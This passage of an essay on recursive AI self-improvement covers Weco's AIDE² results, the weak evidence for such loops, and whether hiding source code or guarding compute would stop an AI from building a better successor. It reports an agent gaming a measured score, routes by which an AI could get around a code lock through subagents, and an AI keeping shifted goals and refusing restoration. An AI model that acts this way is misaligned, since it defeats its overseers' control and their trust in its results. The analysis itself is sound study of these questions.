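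The AI company Weco ran the same kind of test against a much stronger baseline. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, AIDE², in which an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent. The inner agent does AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target score, on a fixed budget. The outer agent keeps a new version only if it does better on data that the inner agent never sees. In the main run, the outer agent was one that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, so a human-built program was improving a different one. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the inner agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

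The final version also matched or beat the human-built agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a subject the run had not included. It divided its effort among five different approaches instead of always refining the best solution so far. It also replaced the full history with short summaries, which cut a typical prompt on two of the benchmarks to about a fiftieth of its former length. In a separate test on code for graphics chips, it cheated less: the share of cases in which it improved the measured score without a matching real gain fell from 55 to 32 percent. One rule it added, meant to avoid choosing lucky high scores, never changed a choice in replays.

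Weco called its swap test an "ignition test" because runaway improvement would need an agent that is better than its maker at running the improvement loop. The test put an improved agent from the middle of the run in the outer role and compared it with the human-built agent. Each did three runs of 50 rewrites, starting from the same inner agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent's main achievement was to do about as well at a job its code had never been selected for. It also got near its final score after roughly 20 steps, against 40 for the human-built agent, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to settle anything, and more runs would cost too much.

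### How good is the evidence for recursion?

Chen, Zhu and Zheng checked how often studies support such claims. They collected 114 studies of working improvement loops, 90 of which described their own system as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 60 percent tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in choosing it, and 22 percent repeated the whole loop and tested the results independently. Twenty-six claimed that the improver itself had become better. Twenty-three of these reported some related comparison, but only four properly compared the original and updated improvers by swapping one for the other with the same starting point and a matched budget. The updated improver did better in three of these tests, and the fourth gave mixed results. In one of the three, which tested a system called MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9.

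They classified Hyperagents as failing the test because the experiment they saw moved the task agent along with the meta agent. They stopped collecting studies in mid-October 2026, and the November version of *Hyperagents* reports the two moves separately, which answers the objection. Their figures also contain some error. An AI assistant did the first round of classification, and a human check of a random sample suggested that the assistant had been too generous. In that sample, only 45 percent of the self-described recursive studies had used fresh tasks.

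They also argue that a loop can easily seem to make progress when it makes none. Suppose a system proposes 99 useless changes, measures each with some random error, and accepts a change whenever its score is the highest yet. Including the original's, there are 100 scores. The second has a one-in-two chance of being the highest so far, the third one in three, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2, and the recorded score rises with each one.

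AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 proposals, and two further runs accepted two and four. These counts are close to what chance would produce, though the calculation assumes errors are more independent than they usually are. The evidence for AIDE² therefore has to come from the outside benchmarks, which did not affect which proposals the loop kept.

### The ceiling of a frozen model

All of these systems edit the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues say that the Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite the scripts that train its model, but they left this out because training is expensive. For now, how much an AI gains by rewriting its code therefore depends on how much a better scaffold can improve the performance of a model whose weights stay the same.

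*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) begins with a limit on total improvement. Suppose a quality score starts at V₀, cannot exceed B, and rises by ηₜ in revision round t. The gains can add up to at most B − V₀, so if the rounds go on forever, the gains must shrink toward zero.

If a system starts at 0.6 on a scale that ends at 1.0 and gains 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05, with each gain half the previous one, it moves to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. It keeps getting closer to 1.0 but never passes it, because the gains add up to at most 0.4. In Yudkowsky's version of Good's argument, this is a chain with k = 0.5. A steady gain of 0.05 per round would reach 1.0 in eight rounds and then have to stop.

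The result is certain because its assumptions are strong. Any score capped at 100 percent will flatten out, even if the system's abilities are still growing, just as a strong student eventually gets full marks on an easy exam. A levelling score on SWE-bench is therefore weak evidence that self-improvement has run out. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that an open-ended goal may have no maximum.

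They assume that a frozen model has a ceiling, the best result it could reach with any scaffold it could build. They also suppose that rewriting the scaffold can widen the range of things the model can do before it reaches that ceiling. For example, an agent might write a script that runs one test in isolation and keep it for later rounds, which would let it check fixes it previously had no way to check. If they are right, progress with frozen weights must eventually stop, but it need not slow steadily before then. Companies' safety frameworks mostly call for new tests after events such as a training run, so they could miss a jump that came from the scaffold. Adding more copies does not raise the ceiling, because choosing the best of several agents' answers can get no higher than the best agent's ceiling.

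The paper's own data are consistent with a limit on improvement but don't prove one. Two Claude models, the stronger Sonnet and the weaker Haiku, revised their work for four rounds on 55 SWE-bench tasks. Sonnet's average gain per extra round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029. But the models stopped working on a task once their solution passed, so each later round had fewer and harder tasks left to improve. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, changes usually got smaller as a session went on, but the same happened in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools. Early drafts change more than late ones whoever writes them, which would explain the pattern without any limit.

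The choice of model mattered far more than the kind of feedback the agents received. Sonnet solved 85 to 89 percent of the tasks, and Haiku solved 44 to 49 percent. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This approach beat more structured methods with a strong model but did worse than them with a medium one, as one would expect if a model's weights limit what a scaffold can achieve.

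The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some evidence that scaffolds widen the range of tasks a model can solve. Its best scaffold more than tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score without changing the weights. It is unclear whether the new scaffold solved tasks that the old one never could, or tasks that the old one would have solved on the fifth or tenth try.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would tell these apart, but they have not run it. It would keep one model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search the code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. Every agent would work through the same tasks for the full number of rounds, even after a success. The main measure would be the share of tasks that at least one of many attempts solves. If that share rises from one scaffold to the next, better scaffolds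 extend what a frozen model can do, whereas if it stays flat, they only help the model reach the same result sooner.

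## Would withholding the source code stop an AI from building a better one?

The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems improve by editing their own scaffolds, so withholding their source code would stop them from improving this way. It would not stop an AI from writing a separate program that works better than the AI itself. People who doubt the value of withholding source code are mostly thinking of such successors.

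The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument, about systems that choose the actions most likely to achieve a goal. A better algorithm is unusually valuable to such a system because it improves everything the system does afterward. Omohundro (2008) considered locking up the hardware and not telling the system how to reach its own machine code. He predicted that an intelligent system would treat these obstacles like any other problem and go to great lengths to overcome them if the payoff was large enough. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the same argument, also imagined an AI whose makers had given it a revulsion to changing its own code. He expected it to build a separate agent to do the computing it would not do itself. He advised accepting that such systems will improve and concentrating on making them behave well.

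Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the point more directly in a short forum note in 2015. He wrote that preventing self-modification is not an effective safety measure because an AI can improve without modifying itself. It could hand its resources and abilities to a subagent, a second AI that it creates to work on its behalf. It could also stay the same and change its surroundings. When a reader asked how improving oneself differs from modifying oneself, Armstrong compared someone who trains to run faster, and so gets to work sooner, with someone who starts telecommuting. The telecommuter saves more time without changing physically. Another reader remarked that people are doing something similar by building AI, since they cannot redesign their own brains.

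In another forum thread, about whether unchangeable code would prevent an intelligence explosion, one participant answered that each AI only needs to be able to build a smarter one, whether or not the new AI's code descends from the old one's. A second participant agreed but thought that ability was an important condition.

The argument depends on four premises:

1. The AI can design AI about as well as the people who made it.
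2. The knowledge it needs exists somewhere other than in its own code.
3. It can get the compute and data that a new system requires.
4. It has a reason to build one, or somebody asks it to.

Hiding the source code affects only the knowledge, and perhaps not much of that.

### Is the AI a good enough designer?

Ben Goertzel, a researcher who has long tried to build general AI, doubted that early systems would be able to improve themselves much. *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010) summarized the institute's fear that an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably quickly reach superhuman intelligence, with goals that left no room for people. Goertzel thought the reasoning made sense given its premises, but he did not accept them. In a comment quoted in the same debate, he said the first human-level systems would not massively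 raise their own intelligence because they would not be smart enough. He also said he had never heard a convincing argument that a toddler-level AI could do so.

Other participants objected that the toddler comparison was misleading, because a program could be worse than a child at most things and much better at writing code. Goertzel still has a point about human-level AI. Most people could not design a language model, so an AI with the abilities of an average person probably couldn't either. It would have to match specialists, but it might do so in programming long before it matched ordinary people in other ways. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, expected that self-improvement could begin in a system with such uneven abilities, and gave EURISKO as an example.

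Current models also have uneven abilities. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that AI writes more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code, but developers have to check it line by line because the AI too often invents something that does not work. A researcher interviewed for the article said that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

Goertzel has since become more optimistic about what AI can do. Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* reports his view that a human-level AI with access to its own code could very quickly become a superintelligence, which seems to conflict with his earlier comment. More recently, in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel proposed telling an agent that falls short of general intelligence to download 25 of his papers, turn them into code and extend itself. He thinks this process could be developed into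 a workable approach. His original objection was about how soon AI would have the necessary skill, and withholding the source code does not delay that.

### Could people hide the design?

One reader of Armstrong's note objected that an AI could not build a strong subagent if it knew neither its own source code nor the principles behind it. As a temporary solution, the reader suggested letting the AI work in the outside world but denying it access to the black box containing its code. This would succeed only if no similar code existed anywhere else.

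Turchin and Denkenberger describe a similar measure. They would deny the AI its source code and special knowledge about AI design, protect the code with cryptography, and physically separate the memory that holds the program from the memory the AI works in. They list access to its own source code as one of the conditions for an AI to start improving itself. But they guess that a confined AI could become 10 to 1,000 times more capable just by learning and by developing better rules for its own thinking. There is little evidence for these numbers, but self-play and self-training support the general point that an AI can improve a good deal through learning alone.

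The hidden-code proposal suits a seed AI built on one group's private discovery, but it does not suit language models. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most language models, in 2017, and Meta published Llama's dimensions along with its weights. Language models also learn from a great deal of AI research, so a model can explain how to build a system of its own kind without seeing its own code. Keeping that knowledge from a model would require removing AI research from its training data, which would leave it of little use to AI researchers.

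The leading companies keep much of their work secret, including their training programs, data and many practical details. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give a rough idea of how much this secrecy matters, because most of their makers don't have access to those secrets. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on December 3, 2026 by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a common index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

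The measured gap depends on the date. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer.

Most other estimates are larger, though they come from different dates. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimates the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, possibly because some open models have had practice on the public tests. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the historical range at 6 to 18 months.

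These gaps don't show what someone could do with public knowledge alone. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a Mozilla report that counted 16 notable open releases. None included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative requires for a model to count as open source, so the companies behind these models have private knowledge of their own. Some have also learned from closed models. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Moonshot used distillation, training K3 on Claude's output, though he thinks this was only part of the reason for K3's success.

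Expert teams have come within months of the best models without the leading companies' source code. An AI without access to its own code would be in a similar position, but to build something better than itself, it would have to make up for the hidden work and then add an improvement. If it worked at the pace of the open-weight companies, withholding the code would delay it by something like three months to a year. A faster AI would be delayed less.

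### A successor needs a training run

Compute is harder to get than knowledge, so an AI that knew exactly how to build its successor would still need someone's data center. If the 16,000 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B ran for two months, one server with eight chips would need more than 300 years to do the same amount of computing.

Even running a finished model can take a lot of equipment. The weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests running it on 64 or more AI chips. Mozilla described K3 as open but said most people who have it can't run it. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

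There are cheaper ways to make a successor. Interconnects notes that open-weight companies have kept up with their closed rivals on far smaller budgets. An AI could also start from an existing open model and train it further, as A-Evolve-Training and R-Zero did. But neither project produced a model close to the best of its time, and a small amount of extra training rarely makes up for a much weaker starting point.

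The builder also has to find out whether the new system is better. Turchin and Denkenberger report a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1 percent improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games between the old and new versions. An AI with broader abilities would need many more kinds of tests, and rare failures would be especially hard to find.

Guarding compute is therefore a better way to prevent an unplanned successor than guarding source code. Large training runs take place in buildings that use a lot of power and money, which makes them harder to hide. But guarding compute doesn't help when a company wants the successor and gives the AI the chips to build it.

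### Would an AI want a better successor?

Any agent that is part of the world it acts on, and can act on it in enough ways, could in principle modify itself. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) therefore ask whether it would want to. Omohundro thought nearly any goal would give it a reason. In the 2010 forum debate, one participant replied that an AI asked to make ten paper clips would have no use for unlimited intelligence. Others answered that if the task was ten a day, indefinitely, the AI would have to worry about interrupted supplies, politics and eventually the lifespan of the sun. The result seems to depend on how the goal is limited. An AI that needs only a good chance of making its ten clips has much less reason to improve than one that wants to be as certain as possible.

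A different objection is that a better successor would be dangerous to the AI that built it. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, applies the usual worry about humans and advanced AI to an AI and its own successor. He uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.

In his example, a paper-clip AI builds a more capable AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts taking apart the hardware its maker runs on. Giving the new AI its maker's goal would not necessarily help. If that goal is to maximize the clips it makes itself, the new AI becomes a stronger competitor for the same materials. The two could share a single score that rises with every clip either one makes, but training does not reliably produce an AI that cares about its score. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests,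 each of which took one key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key earned the most reward. When researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys, even though half of them were useless.

Training on the shared score might likewise have taught the first clip maker to value bending metal, and it might teach the successor to value casting it. The first AI would then see a world full of cast clips as a failure. It could not simply copy its real goals into the successor, because they are spread across its weights and it may be no better than people at reading them.

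Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the risk, improving itself and aligning a successor (making sure it shares its maker's goals). Salib considers all six possible orders. An AI that notices the danger before it can align a successor should wait until it can, while one that can already align its successors never needs to stop. He thinks the most likely order is seeing the risk, then improving, then aligning, because most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon too. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at around human ability, at least if AIs can influence it.

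Turchin and Denkenberger express a related calculation as an inequality. An AI that does not mind risk should leave itself alone if

p₁ > p₂ × p₃

Here p₁ is the AI's chance of reaching its goal without improving itself, p₂ is its chance after extensive self-improvement, and p₃ is the chance that the improvement does not destroy it. They wrote this for an AI trying to take over from humanity, but it works for other goals. Suppose p₁ is 0.3 and p₂ is 0.9. If p₃ is 0.5, the right side, p₂ × p₃, is 0.45 and the AI should improve itself. If p₃ is 0.3, the right side is 0.27 and it should not. If an AI that loses its goals counts as destroyed, Salib is in effect arguing that p₃ is low.

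Salib posted a shorter version of his paper on a forum, where readers raised several problems:

- Some improvements hardly threaten an AI's goals. One reader said that if he were a mind running on silicon, he would happily accept faster processors and more memory. Salib agreed that some changes are safer, but thought they were less likely to produce very large gains.
- An AI could change itself in small steps, check the results and keep backups. Salib answered that if its goals had shifted, the changed AI would want to keep its new goals and would not restore the backup.
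- Simple goals may be easier to pass on. In that case, an AI with a crude and dangerous goal would improve itself sooner than one with complicated human values. Another reader doubted that simplicity would make much difference.
- An AI might face deletion anyway. A risky successor that partly shared its goals could then be better than nothing.

Competition could have a similar effect, since AIs that hold back may lose out to those that don't. Salib thinks that AIs might cooperate better than people do, for example by showing each other their code, and that few would be able to improve themselves at first. This is a lot to rely on, because the first AI able to do so would belong to a company with rivals, and its makers would probably keep building better models whatever it preferred.

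An AI's reluctance to build a better one matters mainly if people leave the decision to it. Salib sets aside AI tools that people use to build better AI, although he calls them a serious danger. Anthropic's staff already use Claude in this way. Salib's forecast about what AIs would choose on their own could still be right, but people can use AI to build successors even if no AI wants one.

### An AI designed not to improve itself

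*Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that people build from algorithms they understand and design not to modify itself extensively. It could still be very powerful, for instance if it ran on an enormous computer cluster. Its makers would continuously monitor its processes and the problems it was working on. They would not have to solve some of the hardest problems in alignment, such as keeping an AI's goals the same while it rewrites itself.

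Withholding the source code would give up whatever the AI could have gained through self-improvement. Nobody knows how much that is, so it is unclear whether careful developers could reach an important level of ability before less careful ones. This is one reason Yudkowsky's institute did not consider only such designs. If self-improvement adds little until late, a large organization with plenty of compute might be able to do without it, but if it adds a lot early on, a smaller group that allowed it could reach that level first.

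Good intentions would not be enough to keep such an AI from improving. People cannot change how their brains do arithmetic, but they invented calculators. An AI that would benefit from thinking differently might similarly build something that thinks that way for it. To prevent this, its makers would have to supervise it constantly or design it so that the way it thinks stays close to the way it would prefer to think.

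A critic who commented on the Arbital entry saw no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems helping to design AI. The critic argued that computers already help design AI, and that their share of the work will grow until people contribute nothing useful. If people can control one year's AI, using it to help design the next year's does not make control much harder, and if they can't control it, they have already lost. A defender replied that AI systems will probably help much more with making AI capable than with making it controllable. EURISKO managed some self-improvement, but Lenat had to handle all the problems of control.

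The defender also said that ordinary training does not count as self-improvement in this sense, because gradient descent leaves people's understanding of the algorithm intact. A frozen chatbot comes close to the design, since people wrote its algorithm and it does not change. But the design also assumes that people can follow the AI's thinking well enough to monitor it, and they cannot yet do that by reading a language model's weights. Another commenter asked how to classify an agent that keeps finding better features in its data and training itself on them. R-Zero raises much the same question, because its training code never changes, yet after a few rounds its makers would struggle to say exactly what it had learned.

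### What a lock is good for

Withholding the source code would slow an AI down. Working from public research would add months of effort, and somebody would probably notice the cost of training. The AI would also lose the easier option of making a series of small edits to a working program.

Withholding the source code also prevents some accidents. One forum participant imagined an AI that decides to overwrite all its beliefs with the digits of pi. An AI that cannot modify itself could not carry out that decision. Lenat drew a similar lesson from EURISKO. Developers can lock the part that does the scoring and leave the rest open to modification, as Zhang and colleagues did with Hyperagents.

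Withholding the source code also gives developers a clearer record of changes. If every change to the code has to go through a person, they know which version was running on a given day and who approved it. If the system's abilities suddenly improve while the code stays the same, they know to look at its weights, its notes or the tools around it. That search is much harder if the AI can edit itself at any time. But the record covers only one system. Turchin and Denkenberger call measures of this kind local, because other teams can run AI without them.

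The leading companies have mostly chosen to give their research agents wide access. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in the RAND study *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that AI systems doing research inside the companies have the same kind of access as trusted employees to the most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took over one of these agents could subtly influence the development of future systems. Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, but they also found that companies do not systematically report how much of their research is done by AI, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI's ideas. The think tank IFP has proposed that companies publish information about these trends and that Congress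 pass laws on incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

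## Why might human researchers be too slow to design strong AI by hand?

If an AI stays out of its own design, people have to do the designing. Alan Turing estimated in 1950 how long that might take. He was thinking of a machine that could hold a typed conversation well enough to pass for a person, and he guessed that it would need about a billion binary digits of storage, half of what he credited to the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Speed didn't worry him, because electronic parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The difficulty lay in writing the program. Turing produced about a thousand digits a day, so he imagined sixty people working at his rate for the fifty years that remained of the century:

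60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 billion digits

Turing's estimate comes to 3,000 years of labor without a day off, and he added that this would be enough only "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a faster method. *Self-improving AI*, an analysis by the computer scientist John Storrs Hall (2007), suggests that Turing probably set the size of the program too low, but that his estimate of the labor was not far-fetched for programmers with modern tools.

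### Turing's child machine

Turing proposed writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, so the program would be short. He assumed the teaching would take about as much work as bringing up a human child. Hall estimates this work at part of one adult's time for 20 years, or less than 1 percent of the labor of writing the adult mind directly.

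Turing did not expect anyone to get the child program right the first time. The experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who has traced a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that would fix it, rather than waiting for a random mutation.

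Some of the details resemble present-day training. Turing expected the teacher to know very little about what was going on inside the pupil, and researchers looking at a language model's weights are in roughly the same position. He also saw that rewards and punishments carry little information, since the pupil learns at most one small fact from each, so he wanted to give the machine instructions in a language as well. He greatly underestimated how much teaching would be needed. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 85,000 years to get through the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3.1. The training program does that reading, using chips and electricity but little of anyone's time.

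### The case for handing the work over

Turing's scheme kept people in charge of designing the child. The modern argument goes further and runs roughly like this:

1. Strong AI has too many interacting parts for anyone to specify by hand.
2. People think slowly and can keep only a few parts in mind at once.
3. Human minds did not evolve for this kind of work.
4. Some automatic process, such as a genetic algorithm or an AI, can do it better.
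5. So people should hand the designing over.

The best argument from complexity is in Clune (2019), *AI-GAs*. Jeff Clune, who later helped to create the Darwin Gödel Machine, wrote that most AI researchers were following a "manual path", inventing building blocks of intelligence one by one and assuming that somebody would eventually put them together. He listed more than fifty, including attention, memory, planning and curiosity, and acknowledged that the list was partial. Fifty parts form 1,225 pairs, and a version of one part may work well with some of the others and badly with the rest. The most ambitious combinations he knew of had joined six to thirteen parts. Clune thought the full job might require something like the Apollo program, but scientific careers reward small teams that publish a few papers a year.

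There is decent evidence that people think slowly, at least by some measures. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates a person's overall information throughput at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. By another measurement, speech carries about 39 bits per second in 17 languages. Two neuroscientists, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, object that the 10-bit limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement (cited in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, 2026). Since designing software is deliberate thought, their objection does little to weaken the evidence that programmers think slowly.

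It is less clear that this limit holds programmers back. Turing's thousand digits a day, spread over eight hours, come to about 0.03 bits per second, nearly 300 times slower than Zheng and Meister's figure. He could have typed far more, so he presumably spent most of his time deciding what to write, and we can learn little from a measure of throughput about how quickly people can do that.

Working memory, the handful of things a person can keep in mind at once, looks like a tighter limit. Psychologists used to put it at about seven items and now more often say four, though *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a rival theory with no fixed number, in which each added item makes all the others less precise. An experiment in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* suggests that people get around the limit by grouping items into chunks. Participants who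 were kept from silently rehearsing a list recalled about three chunks, regardless of the list's length or the size of each chunk. A familiar pair of words took up no more room than a single word. Programmers do something similar when they put a thousand lines of code in one named function and think about the name.

The claim that evolution did not prepare humans to program goes back to Yudkowsky's 2002 paper on seed AI. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex and must place one pixel at a time. Nothing in our ancestors' lives resembled programming, and nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, while chips execute billions of steps. He therefore thought an AI with a sense for code might beat people at programming well before it matched their general intelligence.

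Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex*, a reply from a nonprofit that promotes advanced technology, rejected the comparison. Its author had punched his first 10,000 lines of code into paper cards, and a few lines in a later language could do what had once taken a box of cards. People had been getting better at programming by inventing tools and ideas, and he saw no reason why that should work less well than rewiring the brain. He agreed that computers are much faster at the bookkeeping in programming, but did not accept that this advantage extends to inventing new concepts or understanding the program's subject. He also thought an AI was unlikely to be much better at programming than at everything else.

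The uneven abilities of current models support Yudkowsky's view on that last point. The reply's point about concepts has held up better, because people still decide which code the AI should improve.

None of this evidence shows that an automatic process would do better, since human researchers could be slow at designing strong AI and still be faster than any alternative.

### What became of hand-made parts

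The evidence that automatic processes do better comes mostly from the history of AI. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a leading researcher on learning from rewards, describes four cases. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had spent years building in human understanding of the game. Search succeeded again in Go twenty years later, this time combined with self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical methods that did more computing beat programs that relied on knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks displaced programs that looked for edges and other features people had chosen.

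Sutton's explanation is that computing gets exponentially cheaper, but the effect becomes large only over a period somewhat longer than a typical research project. Within one project, adding human knowledge is the surest way to improve the result. In the long run, that knowledge stops helping and may get in the way, and methods that can use more computing, chiefly search and learning, do better. He concluded that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering those contents.

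Clune found the same trend. In computer vision, people first wrote the whole system by hand. Then they designed detectors for features such as edges and let a learning program decide how to combine them. From about 2012, they had enough data and computing power to let the program learn everything. Clune expected the design of learning programs to go the same way. By 2019, automatic search had already found network structures that beat the best human designs on two standard tests of image recognition. He proposed building an AI-generating algorithm, a fairly simple process that would produce general AI from scratch, much as evolution produced human intelligence. He thought, with high uncertainty, that this approach was more likely than not to produce general AI before manual design did, but he expected manual design to give better systems in the near and middle term.

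So far the middle term has gone as Clune expected, since most language models still use the transformer, which people designed. Sutton's own account of vision has a similar qualification, because the winning networks kept convolution, a human-designed structure that applies the same small detector across the whole image. His history shows that people should not build knowledge into AI by hand. It is much weaker evidence that they should stop designing the programs that learn, because people wrote those programs in every one of his cases.

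### Which methods can go past human level?

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that whether AI would stop at about the level of its makers depends on how they made it. He called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems.

| Method | Extendible? | Chalmers's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct programming | Yes | Almost any program leaves room for improvement |
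| Machine learning | Yes | People can improve the learning algorithm or continue the learning |
| Artificial evolution | Yes | People can improve the evolutionary algorithm or run it longer |
| Copying a human brain in software | Not by itself | A more exact copy is no cleverer, though fast copies could help with research |
| Enhancing living brains | Up to a point | Biology limits speed and perhaps much else |
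| Having children | No | Doing it better does not produce geniuses |

Chalmers argued that if an extendible method produces human-level AI, a more intelligent system will follow soon after, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it. Like Clune and Sutton, he doubted that direct programming would be the method that succeeded, but he thought that if it did, people could improve on it. He considered it possible but not very plausible that the human ability to create intelligence runs out at exactly the human level.

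Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on fast progress, because he stipulated that "soon after" could mean decades. It is compatible with people making every improvement slowly. He also believed in 2010 that the main obstacle was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Sutton's history puts more weight on computing power. If Sutton is right, researchers spent much of their time waiting for cheaper chips, and faster thinkers would have had to wait too, unless they had found ways to do more with the chips they had.

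### Designing a learner instead of a mind

In modern AI, people write a learning program, and training produces nearly everything the finished system knows. This is close to what Turing suggested, and it is the strongest objection to the claim that people are too slow. The argument for handing over the design work assumes that people must either write an intelligent system themselves or give the job to something else, and modern AI fits neither description.

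The learning program can be very short. In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published microgpt, a single file of 200 lines that trains and runs a tiny language model. He wrote that it contains the full algorithm, meaning the network, the procedure that adjusts its weights and the loops that train and run it, and that "everything else is just efficiency". His larger project, nanochat, covers the whole process of making a simple chatbot, from preparing text to a web page where users can talk to it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) and *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) both put its length at roughly 8,000 lines of code.

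Kimi K3 is at the other end of the range. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's official description, lists 2.8 trillion weights, with 104 billion active at a time, and Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* dates their release to July 27, 2026. If a line of nanochat averages 40 characters at eight binary digits each, Turing's sixty programmers would write all of nanochat in about six weeks. They would need about 128,000 years to write out K3's weights, even at one binary digit per weight, which is far too few.

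This comparison slightly understates how much code it takes to train K3. Nobody could train K3 with nanochat, and Moonshot's own software is certainly much longer. The company released three pieces of its training infrastructure along with the weights. But even a program a thousand times as long as nanochat would be tiny compared with the model it produces.

Turing's estimate therefore applies to a task that people no longer attempt. Clune agreed that nobody was likely to program a generally intelligent agent directly, and that training would almost certainly be necessary. Limits on human memory and thinking speed matter much less when the design is a few thousand lines long and a small team can read all of it.

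### Are people too slow at improving the learner?

A weaker version of the argument survives, because even a short program can be hard to improve. What Karpathy calls "just efficiency" covers most of the difference between a toy model and a leading one, and much of AI researchers' work goes into it. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that nanochat trains a model about as capable as GPT-2, a 2019 system from OpenAI, for $48 in about two hours on eight chips. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, some 900 times as much. Cheaper computing accounts for part of that fall and better methods for the rest. There is a good deal of data on how fast people have found such methods.

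Clune's proposal is useful here because it divides the remaining design work into three jobs, which he wanted to automate.

The first job is to choose the network's structure. Researchers have automated this for decades on a small scale, and Clune thought the high cost of doing so would fall, as it had for ordinary training.

The next step is choosing the learning method. One program he describes, called MAML, looks for starting weights from which a network can learn any task of a certain kind in a few steps. It trains the network briefly on one task, measures how well it did, and uses calculus to trace backward through the training to find which starting weights would have led to a better result. Another method, from his group, let a network learn 600 tasks in a row while limiting how much it forgot. Forgetting was also a problem for SEAL. These methods take a lot of computation because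 every step of the search includes a full round of learning.

The third job is supplying material to learn from, which Clune considered the hardest and the least studied. Self-play supplies it for Go, but playing Go won't teach a program to write poetry. Somebody has to decide what counts as a good problem, and a poor choice gives the search no useful feedback. Clune borrowed an example from two other researchers, in which someone tries to evolve intelligence by giving bacteria IQ tests. Every score would be zero until something like a child had evolved, so until then the tests would provide no information. R-Zero's Challenger does a modest version of this job, but only in mathematics.

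People may well be slow at all three jobs, but the objection about billions of digits applies to none of them. The relevant comparison is how many ideas a researcher and a machine doing the same work can each have and test in a year. Part of that year goes to training runs, which take just as long whether a person or a machine had the idea.

### The bootstrap fallacy

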